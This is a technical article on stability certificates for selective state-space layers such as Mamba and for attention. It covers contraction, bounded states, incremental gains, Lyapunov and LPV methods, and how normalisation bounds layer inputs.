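# Stability certificates for selective state-space models and attention

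## Sequence layers and the certificates inherited from recurrent networks

A stability certificate is a mathematical proof about how a sequence model behaves over time. A sequence model takes inputs in order, such as the words of a text or stock price updates, and gives an output at each position. The certificate covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones, and usually comes with a computed number. Some certificates show that the influence of the model's initial state fades, and others show that a small change in the input changes the output by at most a known amount.

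Most methods for certifying stability come from control engineering, and researchers adapted them to recurrent neural networks, whose weights stay fixed after training. These methods fit newer layers less well. Gu and Dao (2023) introduced the selective state-space layer in *Mamba*, which recomputes its coefficients from every input. Attention, the core of the Transformer architecture behind most language models, also uses the input to compute how much each position draws on the others. In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point to large hybrid models that combine attention with Mamba-family layers and match pure Transformers much more efficiently.

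Stability guarantees matter in practice wherever a model runs without a natural stopping point. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) studies models that follow a stock exchange's order book. These models run far past the sequence lengths used in training, so a guarantee has to hold at every length.

### The layers in one notation

An ordinary recurrent network keeps a vector h_t, its state, and updates it from the input u_t by

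h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1} + U u_t).

Training sets the matrices W and U, and after that they never change. The input only shifts the argument of tanh.

A fixed linear state-space layer drops the tanh. It starts from a differential equation, h′ = −λh + Bu, in which the state decays at rate λ > 0 while the input matrix B feeds the input in. The layer then advances this equation in steps of length Δ, its timescale. In the common diagonal design the state splits into separate scalar recurrences, so one number is enough to show the mechanism. Holding the input constant during each step and solving exactly (engineers call this a zero-order hold) gives

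h_t = e^{−λΔ} h_{t-1} + (1 − e^{−λΔ}) (B/λ) u_t,  y_t = C h_t.

The readout C turns the state into the output y_t. Since λ, Δ, B and C are all constants, the layer is a convolution, in which each output is a sum of past inputs with weights that depend only on how long ago they arrived. This made these layers fast to train but poor at selecting inputs by their content. Gu and Dao tested this with a task called Selective Copying, in which a model must reproduce marked tokens (units of input, such as words or parts of words) scattered at random among filler. A plain network reached 18.3 per cent accuracy with fixed layers and 97.0 per cent with selective layers.

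The selective layer keeps λ fixed and computes everything else from the current input:

h_t = e^{−λΔ_t} h_{t-1} + (1 − e^{−λΔ_t}) (B_t/λ) u_t,  y_t = C_t h_t.

Mamba obtains the timescale Δ_t by applying softplus, log(1 + e^z), to a linear function of the input, so Δ_t is always positive. The two coefficients in the update add up to one, so each step is a weighted average of the old state and a target, B_t u_t/λ, which Humphries and Midgley call the equilibrium. With λ = 1, a timescale of 0.01 keeps 99 per cent of the old state and a timescale of 3 keeps 5 per cent. The layer uses small timescales to skip filler words and large ones to clear its memory at the start of a new document.

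In the recurrence and readout of such a layer, only the decay rates and the weight of a direct path from u_t to the output are fixed parameters. In a full Mamba block, u_t is the block's input after a normalisation, a linear projection, a short convolution and an activation function.

The equations also vary between versions, and this affects which proofs apply. The Mamba paper describes the zero-order hold, but the released code for Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 uses Δ_t B_t u_t as the input term, a rule that Lahoti and colleagues derive and name exponential-Euler. The transition, meaning the factor on the old state, is the same under both rules, but the input term in the code grows without limit as the timescale Δ_t grows, so arguments that rely on the weighted average need an upper bound on Δ_t. Mamba-2 also shares a single decay factor across the entries of a state. Mamba-3 has complex-valued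 transitions, which rotate the state as well as shrink it, so a proof that needs a real factor between 0 and 1 does not cover them.

Attention looks quite different at first. It projects the input at each position to three vectors, a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t, and averages the values seen so far:

y_t = Σ_{j≤t} exp(q_t·k_j/√d) v_j / Σ_{j≤t} exp(q_t·k_j/√d),

where d is the length of the keys. This is softmax attention in its causal form, in which a position may not look ahead. It has no compact state, and a model that generates text this way has to store every earlier key and value.

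Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a product φ(q_t)·φ(k_j), where φ is a simple function that keeps all entries positive. The factor φ(q_t) does not depend on j, so it comes out of both sums, and what remains inside them is a pair of running totals:

S_t = S_{t-1} + φ(k_t) v_tᵀ,  n_t = n_{t-1} + φ(k_t),  y_t = S_tᵀ φ(q_t) / (n_t·φ(q_t)).

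This recurrence is linear attention. Its state S_t is a matrix with one row per feature of the key and one column per entry of the value, and the vector n_t is used for normalisation. The key, query and value correspond to B_t, C_t and u_t in the selective layer. The factor on the old state is exactly 1, so nothing decays. Mamba-2 adds a decay factor to this recurrence and omits the normaliser. Delta-rule layers such as Gated DeltaNet erase part of the stored matrix before writing to it.

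Softmax attention can be written in the same form, but only formally. *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2024) expands the exponential as a Taylor series, which turns φ into an infinite list of products of the query's entries and gives the state infinitely many dimensions. The paper also folds the normaliser into the recurrence, so that the factor on the old state becomes the previous normaliser divided by the current one, a form also used in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025). That factor can exceed 1. If the previous query gave the stored keys a total weight of 10 and the current query gives them and the new key a total of 2, the factor is 5. The output does not blow up, because it is still an average of values, but any test based only on the transition would fail.

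| Layer | Factor on the old state | Fixed after training | Computed from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | W, inside a tanh | W, U | the shift U u_t |
| Fixed linear state-space layer | e^{−λΔ} | λ, Δ, B, C | no coefficient |
| Selective state-space layer | e^{−λΔ_t} | λ | Δ_t, B_t, C_t |
| Linear attention | 1 | the projections and φ | k_t, v_t, q_t |
| Softmax attention | none with a finite state | the projections | k_t, v_t, q_t and every averaging weight |

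### What a certificate can claim

"Stable" can refer to several properties, and a layer can have one without another. The recurrence h_t = 0.9 h_{t-1} + u_t has all of them, so it is a useful baseline for comparison.

A model is *contracting* if the effect of its starting state dies out exponentially. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) defines this as requiring that two runs on the same inputs from starting states a and b satisfy |h_t − h′_t| ≤ K α^t |a − b|, for some constant K and some α below 1. The constant K allows the gap between the runs to widen for a while before it closes. In the yardstick, the inputs cancel and the gap is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so runs that start 1 apart are about 0.005 apart after 50 steps. A weaker property is to be *non-expansive*, which means that the gap never grows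 but need not shrink. The running sum h_t = h_{t-1} + u_t, the scalar version of linear attention's memory, is non-expansive but not contracting, because any initial gap stays the same size forever.

*Bounded-input bounded-state stability* means that inputs of limited size produce states of limited size. If |u_t| ≤ 1 and the yardstick starts at 0, its state stays between −10 and 10. The running sum is not stable in this sense, since a constant input of 1 takes it to t after t steps. A selective layer with the exact zero-order hold is stable for any timescales if its equilibria are bounded, because each new state is a weighted average of the previous state and the current equilibrium. If neither exceeds M in magnitude, the new state doesn't either.

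Boundedness does not imply forgetting, though. The recurrence h_t = tanh(3h_{t-1}) stays between −1 and 1, but runs that start at 0.1 and −0.1 settle near 0.995 and −0.995, respectively. In higher dimensions, nearby runs can also separate rapidly. Manchester and colleagues note that recurrent networks with sigmoid activations always have bounded states but can be chaotic within those bounds.

*Input-to-state stability* requires a bound on the state with two parts, one that depends on the starting state and fades with time, and one that depends on the size of the input. For the yardstick, the bound is |h_t| ≤ 0.9^t |h_0| + 10 max|u|. The state must die away when there is no input, so the tanh(3h_{t-1}) example is not input-to-state stable. Centorrino, Gokhale and colleagues (2023), in *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights*, list input-to-state stability among the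 consequences of contraction, together with a unique resting point when the dynamics do not change over time and convergence to a periodic response when the input is periodic. These consequences are why so much of the literature aims for contraction first.

The remaining properties compare runs on different inputs. A *Lipschitz constant* is the largest ratio of output change to input change. The function x² has none over all real numbers, because its slope grows without limit, but on the interval from −M to M its constant is 2M. The distinction between global and local constants matters here because B_t u_t is a product of two quantities that both depend on the layer's input.

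*Incremental gain* is a Lipschitz constant for the map from input sequences to output sequences that holds at every sequence length. If two runs of the yardstick start from the same state and their inputs never differ by more than δ, their gap after t steps is at most δ(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(t−1)), which is less than δ/(1 − 0.9) = 10δ. A constant input difference of δ brings the gap arbitrarily close to 10δ, so the gain is exactly 10 in the sup-norm, which measures a sequence by its largest entry. The running sum has no finite gain, because the same input difference produces a gap of tδ after t steps.

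Control papers often use the ordinary gain, but a claim about robustness to small changes needs the incremental one. *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025), for instance, defines the L2 gain by comparing the energy of the output (its sum of squares) with that of the input, which amounts to comparing a run with the zero run. The two gains agree for linear layers but can differ greatly for nonlinear ones. For example, the function u sin u never exceeds u in size, so its ordinary gain is 1, but its slope grows without limit, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

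### Norms of the transition

For an ordinary recurrent network the simplest certificate takes one line. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, consider two states h and h′ that receive the same input. The term U u_t is common to both and drops out, tanh never increases a difference, and so

‖tanh(Wh + Uu) − tanh(Wh′ + Uu)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖h − h′‖,

where ‖W‖ is the most by which W can stretch any vector. If ‖W‖ is below 1, the network contracts at that rate. For an activation whose slope can reach L the condition becomes ‖W‖ < 1/L. To enforce it in training, they clipped the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches along its principal directions, after every gradient step. The idea is older than their paper: *RNNs of RNNs* (2021) traces it to Herbert Jaeger's 2001 "echo-state" condition.

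A contracting network cannot have long-term memory. Miller and Hardt prove that its state can be closely approximated from its most recent inputs alone, and they give a formula for how many inputs are needed. For the yardstick with inputs of size at most 1, the last 66 inputs determine the state to within 0.01. On their benchmarks, the constraint barely reduced the performance of ordinary recurrent networks. It had a larger effect on the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates, in language modeling. The LSTM's perplexity on the Wikitext-2 text collection, where lower is better, rose from 95.7 to 113.2.

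The LSTM is an early example of the difficulty with selective layers. It multiplies part of its state by a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input and the previous state. Because the norm of a fixed matrix can't bound this factor, "Stable Recurrent Models" assumes bounded inputs and weights, which keep the largest possible gate value below 1. The paper describes its stability conditions as fairly restrictive, and they tighten quickly as the largest gate value approaches 1. At 0.99, the matrix that feeds the previous state into the forget gate must have a norm below 0.0001.

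A selective layer is easier to certify in one respect, because its timescale depends on the input but not on the state. Two runs on the same inputs therefore share every transition, and their gap is multiplied by exactly e^{−λΔ_t} at each step. However, softplus has no positive minimum, so unless something limits its argument, the timescale can be arbitrarily close to 0 and the transition arbitrarily close to 1. No single factor below 1 then bounds the transition for all inputs, so the gap never grows but has no guaranteed rate of decay. A floor, meaning a positive lower bound on the timescale, restores that guarantee. Linear attention has a factor of 1 by construction, so it would need a change of design to get a decay rate.

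Gains run into a further problem. Two runs on different inputs have different transitions, a_t and ã_t, and subtracting one update from the other gives

h_t − h̃_t = a_t (h_{t-1} − h̃_{t-1}) + (a_t − ã_t) h̃_{t-1} + (difference of the input terms).

The middle term is zero when the weights are fixed. In a selective layer, it is the change in the transition multiplied by the state, so bounding the gain also requires a bound on the state. Analysis by *frozen selection* holds the coefficients at their values from one run, so it omits this term and can underestimate how strongly the real layer reacts.

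### Quadratic Lyapunov functions

The norm test is stricter than it needs to be. The matrix A with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, so repeated multiplication by A drives every state to zero, but the first step can more than double a vector's length. A better measure of size is V(h) = h₁² + 6h₂², which decreases at every step from every nonzero state and so proves stability.

V is a quadratic Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every run. In general, V(h) = hᵀPh, where P is a positive definite matrix chosen so that AᵀPA − P is negative definite. This condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) because it is linear in the unknown P, and convex optimisation software can solve it reliably. For a fixed A, a suitable P exists exactly when the system is stable. For linear systems, such a P also proves contraction, because the difference between two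 runs on the same inputs obeys the same equation as the state without input.

A larger LMI, the bounded real lemma, certifies the L2 gain of a fixed linear layer. Massai and colleagues build their state-space layers to satisfy this LMI for every setting of the trainable parameters. For the yardstick with the state as output, P = 10 satisfies the LMI for every claimed gain γ above 10, and no P satisfies it for γ below 10, so the LMI recovers the exact gain of 10.

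All of this assumes a single matrix A. Manchester and colleagues pair the matrix above with its mirror image, whose rows are (0, 0) and (2, 0.5), to show that the average of two stable matrices can be unstable. The same pair shows that when the input picks the transition, checking each transition separately does not establish stability. Each matrix has largest eigenvalue 0.5 and its own Lyapunov function, but the product of the two has an eigenvalue of 4, so the state can quadruple every two steps when they alternate.

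The usual fix is to require a common quadratic Lyapunov function, a single matrix P that works for every transition the layer can generate. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025) take this approach in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*. They treat the signal that selects the coefficients as separate from the signal that drives the state, although in Mamba both come from the same token, and they require their inequality to hold for every value the selecting signal may take. This condition is restrictive for full matrices. Mamba's real diagonal transitions automatically satisfy a weak form of it, because each one shrinks every coordinate of the state, so the sum of their squares never rises without input. How fast it falls depends again on the timescale.

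### Slope bounds on the activation

Lyapunov functions on their own handle linear systems. To include activation functions, Manchester and colleagues use the fact that common activations have slopes between 0 and 1, possibly after rescaling. So if two inputs to an activation differ by p and the corresponding outputs differ by r, then pr ≥ r².

A scalar case shows how the inequality enters the proof. Let h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} − tanh(h_{t-1}) + u_t. Adding up norms gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the test fails. Now let e be the gap between two runs and r the resulting gap in tanh. The next gap is 0.5e − r, and its square is

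0.25e² − er + r² = 0.25e² − (er − r²) ≤ 0.25e²,

because er − r² is never negative. The gap at least halves at every step. The norm test missed this because it ignores the sign of the tanh term, which here works against the linear one.

The general method does the same with matrices. It multiplies each neuron's slope inequality by an unknown positive multiplier and adds the results to the condition that V decreases. A solver then searches for P and the multipliers together. If the weights are also unknown, as in training, their products with the other unknowns would make the problem nonlinear. Rewriting the update as E h_t = F h_{t-1} + …, where E is an invertible matrix, absorbs those products. *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (Revay and Manchester, 2019) uses this form, and setting both E and P to the identity in its conditions recovers the norm test of Miller and Hardt.

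Certificates of this type can be tight. For image classifiers on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, Manchester and colleagues show certified Lipschitz constants quite close to the largest sensitivities found by searching for bad perturbations. Those networks had fixed weights and did not multiply activations together.

The method stops working for the newer layers because they multiply signals together, whereas a slope bound applies to a known function of one signal. In a selective layer, the input matrix B_t multiplies u_t, the transition multiplies the state and C_t multiplies the result, and each of these factors depends on the input. The slope of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so no slope bound exists unless the range of the activations is limited. Layer normalisation, which rescales each input vector to a standard size, can limit this range because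 its output always lies in a bounded set determined by its parameters. Humphries and Midgley propagate this set through the rest of the block with interval arithmetic.

Products of input-dependent terms also complicate attention, where the averaging weights and the values they multiply both depend on the input. Softmax self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. It also has no finite state whose size a matrix P could measure, so a certificate has to bound the map from the input sequence to the output sequence directly.

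## Choosing the claim, the inputs it covers and the norm

"Stable" and "robust" can each refer to any of four claims about a sequence layer. These claims compare different runs and rest on different assumptions, so the first step in a stability proof is to choose which one to prove.

| Claim | What it compares | What a selective layer needs for it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | runs on the same inputs from different starting states | a floor on the timescale |
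| Bounded state | nothing; it concerns one run at a time | bounded equilibria B_t u_t/λ, with the exact zero-order hold |
| Bounded response (a finite incremental gain) | runs on different inputs from the same starting state | a bounded state, and a limit on how fast the coefficients change with the input |
| Unchanged decision | the model's final choice on different inputs | a bounded response through the whole model, and a large enough lead for the winning score |

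Forgetting and a bounded state have few assumptions in common. Forgetting requires no limit on B_t or u_t, whereas a bounded state requires that limit but no floor.

Bounding a model's response to changed inputs takes more work than showing that its states stay bounded. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, prove that Mamba's states stay bounded and give a separate bound for changed inputs. That second bound grows linearly with sequence length, so it gives no incremental gain.

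### Which claim implies which

Control theorists' term for forgetting is incremental asymptotic stability, in which all runs on the same input converge. Their term for bounded response is incremental input-to-state stability, which also limits the gap between runs on different inputs. *Backstepping design for incremental stability* (2010) credits Angeli's 2002 work with the modern definitions of both. For linear systems, ordinary stability implies incremental stability. A selective layer is linear in its state but not in its input, so this implication holds only in part.

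A system can forget its initial state while its state grows without bound. If h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + t, for example, the gap between any two runs halves at every step, but both runs go to infinity. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (2016) gives counterexamples showing that incremental stability does not imply *convergent dynamics*, in which one bounded run attracts all the others, or vice versa. The two properties are equivalent when the state stays inside a closed, bounded region, so it helps to prove boundedness first. For a selective layer with the exact zero-order hold and equilibria of size at most M, the interval from −M to M is such a region.

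A system with a bounded state may still never forget its starting value, depending on which inputs are allowed. *A remark on the converging-input converging-state property* gives the example x′ = (−1 + u)x with u between 0 and 1, where the input u sets the decay rate. The state never grows, and it goes to zero whenever the input does. But under a constant input of 1, the state keeps its starting value forever. If u is restricted to at most 0.9, the state decays at a rate of at least 0.1 under every input. In a selective layer, a lower bound on the timescale likewise ensures a minimum decay rate.

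The guaranteed rate in the forgetting claim also matters. *Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) gives an example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1 and each update squares it. The example treats 0 and 1 as the same point, which closes the interval into a circle. Every run converges to that point, so in a sense the system forgets where it started. But a start at 0.999 takes 13 steps to fall below 0.01, a start at 0.999999 takes 23, and no single rate holds for every start. Squaring is also reversible on this interval, so every current state has an infinite possible past, and knowing the whole input history does not narrow down the current state.

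A rate shared by all starting states and inputs rules this out. On a closed and bounded state space, such a rate guarantees exactly one response to each input history, and Ortega and Rossmannek show that this response then depends continuously on the history. Two histories count as close here when their recent entries are close, even if their distant pasts differ. Engineers call this continuity *fading memory*.

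Fading memory is a weaker property than a bounded response. *Echo state networks are universal* (2018) points out that fading memory contains no information about how fast a system forgets its inputs. It doesn't guarantee a finite gain either. Suppose a layer's state tends to √|u| under a constant input u. This limit depends continuously on u, but changing u from 0 to 0.0001 changes the limit by 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the ratio grows without bound for smaller changes.

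A finite gain guarantees bounded outputs for bounded inputs if the zero-input run is bounded, because every other run stays within a known distance of it. It does not guarantee forgetting. The recurrence h_t = h_{t-1} has gain 0 because it ignores its input, but it never forgets its initial state. An unchanged decision implies none of the other claims, since a model that always gives the same answer can have any internal behaviour. Using a gain to prove that a decision is unchanged also requires the margin by which the winning answer leads on that input.

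### Forgetting without a bounded response

Take a selective layer with λ = 1, a constant timescale Δ and an input matrix equal to the input itself, B_t = u_t. The choice is not far-fetched, because Mamba computes B_t as a linear function of the layer's input. The update is

h_t = e^{−Δ} h_{t-1} + (1 − e^{−Δ}) u_t².

If two runs start from different states but receive the same inputs, the gap between their states is multiplied by e^{−Δ} at every step, whatever the inputs are. Under a constant input u, the state tends to u². Raising the input from 100 to 101 therefore moves the limit from 10,000 to 10,201, a change of 201, while raising it from 1,000 to 1,001 moves the limit by 2,001. The ratio of the change in the limit to the change in the input has no upper bound, so the layer has no global incremental gain.

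A standard estimate from contraction theory, which Humphries and Midgley use in its continuous-time form, shows what is missing. Suppose that a layer shrinks gaps by a factor α below 1 at each step, and that changing the input by δ changes the next state by at most Lδ, from any state the runs can reach. The gap g_t between two runs then satisfies

g_t ≤ α g_{t-1} + Lδ,

and from a common start it never exceeds Lδ/(1 − α). In an ordinary recurrent network with ‖W‖ < 1 the input passes through a fixed matrix U, so L = ‖U‖ and the gain is at most ‖U‖/(1 − ‖W‖) for all inputs. There, forgetting brings a bounded response with it, and it is easy to overlook that L was a separate assumption. In the u² layer, L is 2M(1 − e^{−Δ}) for inputs of size at most M. The gain is therefore 2M, which is perfectly usable on a small input set and infinite over all inputs.

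Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar (2026) face the same obstacle in *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control*, where they use a full Mamba network to predict and control physical systems. If f and g have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g and are bounded in size by M_f and M_g, their product has Lipschitz constant M_f L_g + M_g L_f. For u times u, this is 2M again. Without the bounds, the formula gives no number, so Cevaal and colleagues argue only for a local Lipschitz constant.

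A full block adds more products. If the readout C_t also equals the input, the output tends to u³, and raising the input from 100 to 101 raises the output by 30,301. The gate at the end of the block then multiplies the result by another function of the input.

An analysis that freezes the selection misses this behavior. If B is fixed at 100, its value in the run with input 100, the layer becomes linear in its remaining input. Changing that input to 101 then moves the limit from 10,000 to 10,100, a change of 100 rather than the 201 that occurs when B varies with the input. Around the run with input 0, the frozen layer has B = 0 and ignores its input. Every frozen analysis of this layer gives a finite gain, |B|, but doesn't show that |B| grows with the input.

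A result that treats selection and driving input separately can still apply to Mamba, depending on the claim. Zubić and Scaramuzza prove forgetting when the driving input is zero and the selection keeps varying. These conditions don't occur in a real Mamba run, but the result carries over because the difference between two runs on the same tokens obeys exactly the state equation with no driving input.

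Their theorem on input-to-state stability assumes a uniform bound on the input matrix, which the u² layer satisfies only if its inputs are bounded. Even then, the theorem bounds the size of the state but not how far apart two runs with different selections can drift. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) calls for the same caution, because its result on the growth rate of small deviations holds the coefficients at their values from one run.

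### Stability about the origin

Control engineers worked with systems whose coefficients vary, called linear parameter-varying (LPV) systems, long before Mamba. An LPV system is linear in its state, and its coefficients depend on a *scheduling variable* ρ that stays within a known set. The usual stability test is to look for a common quadratic Lyapunov function. A system that passes returns to zero from any starting state when it has no input. Any further guarantees depend on where ρ comes from.

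Even if a scalar state decays to zero without input, two runs with the same input may never converge. Let h_t = ρ h_{t-1} + w, where the previous state determines ρ. The value of ρ is 0 when h_{t-1} is at most 2, 0.9 when h_{t-1} is at least 9, and rises smoothly in between. Since ρ never exceeds 0.9, V = h² passes the test, and without input the state shrinks by at least a tenth at every step. But under the constant input w = 1, a run that starts at 1 stays at 1, because 0 · 1 + 1 = 1, and a run that starts at 10 stays at 10, because 0.9 · 10 + 1 = 10. If the input determined ρ instead, both runs would use the same value of ρ, and the gap between them would shrink by at least a tenth per step.

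*Pitfalls of Guaranteeing Asymptotic Stability in LPV Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Koelewijn, Sales Mazzoccante and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this failure in a control loop. The plant is x′ = −x − x³ + u. Writing ρ for x² turns it into x′ = −(1 + ρ)x + u, which is linear in x if one treats ρ as an independent quantity between 0 and 9. The added controller is meant to bring the output to a chosen reference value and cancel any constant disturbance. The standard LPV analysis gives the weighted loop an L2 gain of 0.98, which meets the specification.

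In simulation with the reference at 0.5, the output settles at the reference for small disturbances. With disturbances of −7 and −8, it oscillates around the reference indefinitely, even though ρ stays within its permitted range.

The reason lies in how the Lyapunov function behaves away from the origin. Take a constant input w̄ with equilibrium state ξ̄, and measure V from ξ̄. Its rate of change has two parts. The test makes one of them negative. The other contains

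A(ρ)ξ̄ + B(ρ)w̄,

which is the velocity the system would have at ξ̄ if the scheduling variable had the value ρ. At the origin, with no input, this is zero for every ρ. At any other equilibrium it is zero when ρ has the equilibrium's own value, but it can differ from zero for other values, and then V can rise. An external scheduling variable that settles to a constant makes the extra part vanish in time, so the test covers every equilibrium. A state-dependent one offers no such assurance.

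Koelewijn and colleagues also tested the original Lyapunov function on their example, using a grid of references up to 2 and disturbances up to 8 in size. They could prove convergence with it only after shrinking both ranges to about 40 per cent of their original size. Another Lyapunov function might work on larger ranges, but they recommend moving to incremental stability, which compares arbitrary runs with each other rather than singling out the origin.

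A single selective layer avoids the trap for forgetting, because its coefficients depend only on the input. The trap applies again when a model generates text, since each new token depends on earlier outputs and therefore on the state. A similar problem arises for a bounded response, where the mismatch between two runs' coefficients multiplies the state, as in the expression above.

### Where a bounded input set comes from

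The inputs to a language model's first layer are bounded because each token's vector comes from a finite table. Humphries and Midgley bound their model's inputs by clipping every market feature at extreme quantiles of the training data. Deeper layers receive sums of earlier layers' outputs, which neither of these limits bounds directly, but normalisation provides a bound at every block.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of a vector's d entries, divides by their spread, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

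LN(x) = γ (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where σ² is the variance of the entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Let z be the vector before scaling and shifting. Its entries sum to zero and their squares sum to less than d. If one entry equals a, the other d − 1 entries must sum to −a, so their squares sum to at least a²/(d − 1). Adding a² gives a²d/(d − 1) < d, hence |a| < √(d − 1). With 64 entries, no normalised value can exceed 7.94, whatever the raw input was.

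Root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation, which Cevaal and colleagues use, does not subtract the mean. It adds ε to the average squared entry and divides each entry by the square root of the result. The squares of the normalised entries again sum to less than d, so each entry's magnitude is below √d, or 8 for 64 entries, before the learned scale is applied.

Interval arithmetic then propagates this set by computing lower and upper bounds for each coordinate after every projection, convolution, activation and product. For a selective layer, this gives an upper bound on the size of B_t u_t/λ, and therefore on the size of the state. The interval for the timescale's pre-activation gives lower and upper bounds on the timescale.

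The method is safe, but it does not track how quantities depend on one another, so a careless application can give a bound that is mostly slack. Humphries and Midgley fix two sources of this slack. One arises right after the normalisation, where bounding each entry separately allows all of them to reach their maximum together, even though the limit on the sum of their squares makes this impossible. They avoid this by bounding the normalisation and the next linear map jointly. For a row of 32 weights equal to 1 and 32 equal to −1, with γ = 1, the joint bound is 64 and the entry-by-entry bound is about 508.

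The other loss occurs in the recurrence a h + (1 − a)c, where the transition a appears twice. If a lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and both h and c are at most 1 in size, an interval evaluator uses a = 0.9 in the first term and a = 0.1 in the second, which gives a bound of 1.8. The true bound is 1, because the expression is a weighted average of h and c. Over repeated steps, the interval bound on the state grows to 9. On a trained model whose timescales ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, generic interval propagation gave a bound on the state about 95 times too large.

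Normalisation is a drawback when the claim is a bounded response to changes in the raw input, because it can magnify small changes. A vector with nearly equal entries has almost no variance, so layer normalisation divides by little more than √ε and magnifies small differences by a factor of nearly 1/√ε, which is about 316 for the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵. RMS normalisation also magnifies small differences near the zero vector. With the same ε, raising all entries from 0 to 0.001 moves the normalised entries from 0 to about 0.3.

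Humphries and Midgley examined trained blocks with bounded timescales. In these blocks, layer normalisation stretched small changes by a factor of at most 3.9 at inputs that actually occurred, and by about 653 at a constant input. A certificate for every raw input must cover constant inputs, so its bound has to include at least the larger factor, even if the model never receives such an input. Humphries and Midgley therefore measure changes after the normalisation.

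One could instead restrict the claim to inputs whose standard deviation is at least some value s. With γ = 1, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of layer normalisation is then at most 1/s. But someone has to verify this condition wherever the certificate relies on it. Forgetting and bounded-state claims don't need the condition, because they depend only on the set of possible normalised values, not on how quickly those values change with the input.

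### Local and global claims

"Local" can mean over a stated bounded set or near a single input, and the resulting gains differ greatly. The u² layer has an infinite gain over all inputs, a gain of 16 over inputs of size at most 8, and a gain of 0.22 over inputs within 0.01 of 0.1.

A claim for every input in a large set suits a layer that will run unattended, because nobody has to inspect the data that arrive later. But its bound has to combine the worst timescale, the largest state and the largest readout, even if no actual input produces them together. A claim around a single input can use the timescales and states of that run, so it suits a check on one recorded decision, where the margin between answers is also known. This choice can determine whether a bound is useful. Humphries and Midgley's bounds for every normalised input exceed the changes that gradient attacks find by more than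 five orders of magnitude, while their bounds around given inputs exceed them by a factor of at most 12.7 for small enough changes.

Neither form replaces the other. A small gain around one run gives no information about runs outside its neighbourhood, and the gain has to be computed again for each new input.

### Three ways to measure a change

A gain also depends on the norm used to measure the size of a sequence. Besides the sup-norm, one can use the *energy norm*, or L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, or the *largest-token norm*, which is the largest Euclidean length of the vector at any position.

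The sup-norm suits errors that affect each feature separately and never stop, such as rounding in a stream of prices, and it works well with interval arithmetic. But it can be small even when the combined change is large. For example, changing all 4,096 coordinates of a vector by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in the sup-norm but 0.64 in the Euclidean norm.

The largest-token norm suits learned token vectors, whose individual coordinates usually have no separate meaning. It allows any number of positions to change, provided that each moves by a limited distance. It also suits the averaging in attention, because if the weights were fixed, changing every value vector by at most δ would change each output by at most δ at any sequence length. The energy norm gives no such length-independent bound. If all T outputs copy the first value vector, a change to that vector appears T times, so its energy norm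 grows by a factor of √T.

The energy norm, which the bounded real lemma uses, suits disturbances that are limited in total, such as a brief fault. The recurrence h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + u_t has a gain of 10 in both the energy norm and the sup-norm, but which gain gives the tighter bound depends on how the input changes. If every input in a run of 10,000 steps changes by δ, the input change has energy norm 100δ, so the energy gain limits each state's change only to 1,000δ, while the sup-norm gain limits it to 10δ. If a single input changes by δ, the energy gain limits the energy norm of the whole response to 10δ. The sup-norm gain limits each state's change to 10δ, which still allows an energy norm of 1,000δ over 10,000 steps.

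## Showing that a diagonal selective layer forgets its starting state

Mamba's diagonal layers are stable because their parameterization keeps each decay rate λ and the timescale Δ_t positive. The code stores the logarithm of λ and exponentiates it before use, and it applies a softplus to obtain Δ_t. The transition e^{−λΔ_t} therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every input and every trained model.

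Take two runs of one scalar state on the same inputs. The input terms cancel, each step multiplies the gap by e^{−λΔ_t}, and after t steps

|h_t − h′_t| = e^{−λ(Δ_1 + … + Δ_t)} |h_0 − h′_0|.

So the two runs never move further apart. The formula is an equality, so the argument loses no precision, unlike the norm tests for recurrent networks. It holds for each coordinate of the state with that coordinate's own λ, so the gap shrinks in both the Euclidean norm and the sup-norm. A Mamba block also stores a few recent inputs for its short convolution. If the convolution has width 4, two runs on the same inputs have the same stored inputs after three steps, and the formula applies from then on.

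### One flow, read at irregular times

The sum in the exponent behaves like elapsed time. Write τ_t = Δ_1 + … + Δ_t for this accumulated time, and consider the differential equation

dh/dτ = −λh + w(τ),

where the driving term w equals B_s u_s throughout the interval from τ_{s−1} to τ_s. Solving the equation across one interval gives exactly the layer's zero-order-hold update, so h_t is the value of the continuous solution at time τ_t. The input decides how far the clock advances at each token and what drives the system in the meantime. It has no influence on λ.

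*A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* uses this picture to prove that the state stays bounded, and Zubić and Scaramuzza likewise treat the scan as a sampling rule that the layer applies token by token. Switching between stable transitions can produce an unstable product, and the picture also shows why a diagonal layer avoids this. All the transitions of one scalar state come from the same λ, and their product is the same in any order.

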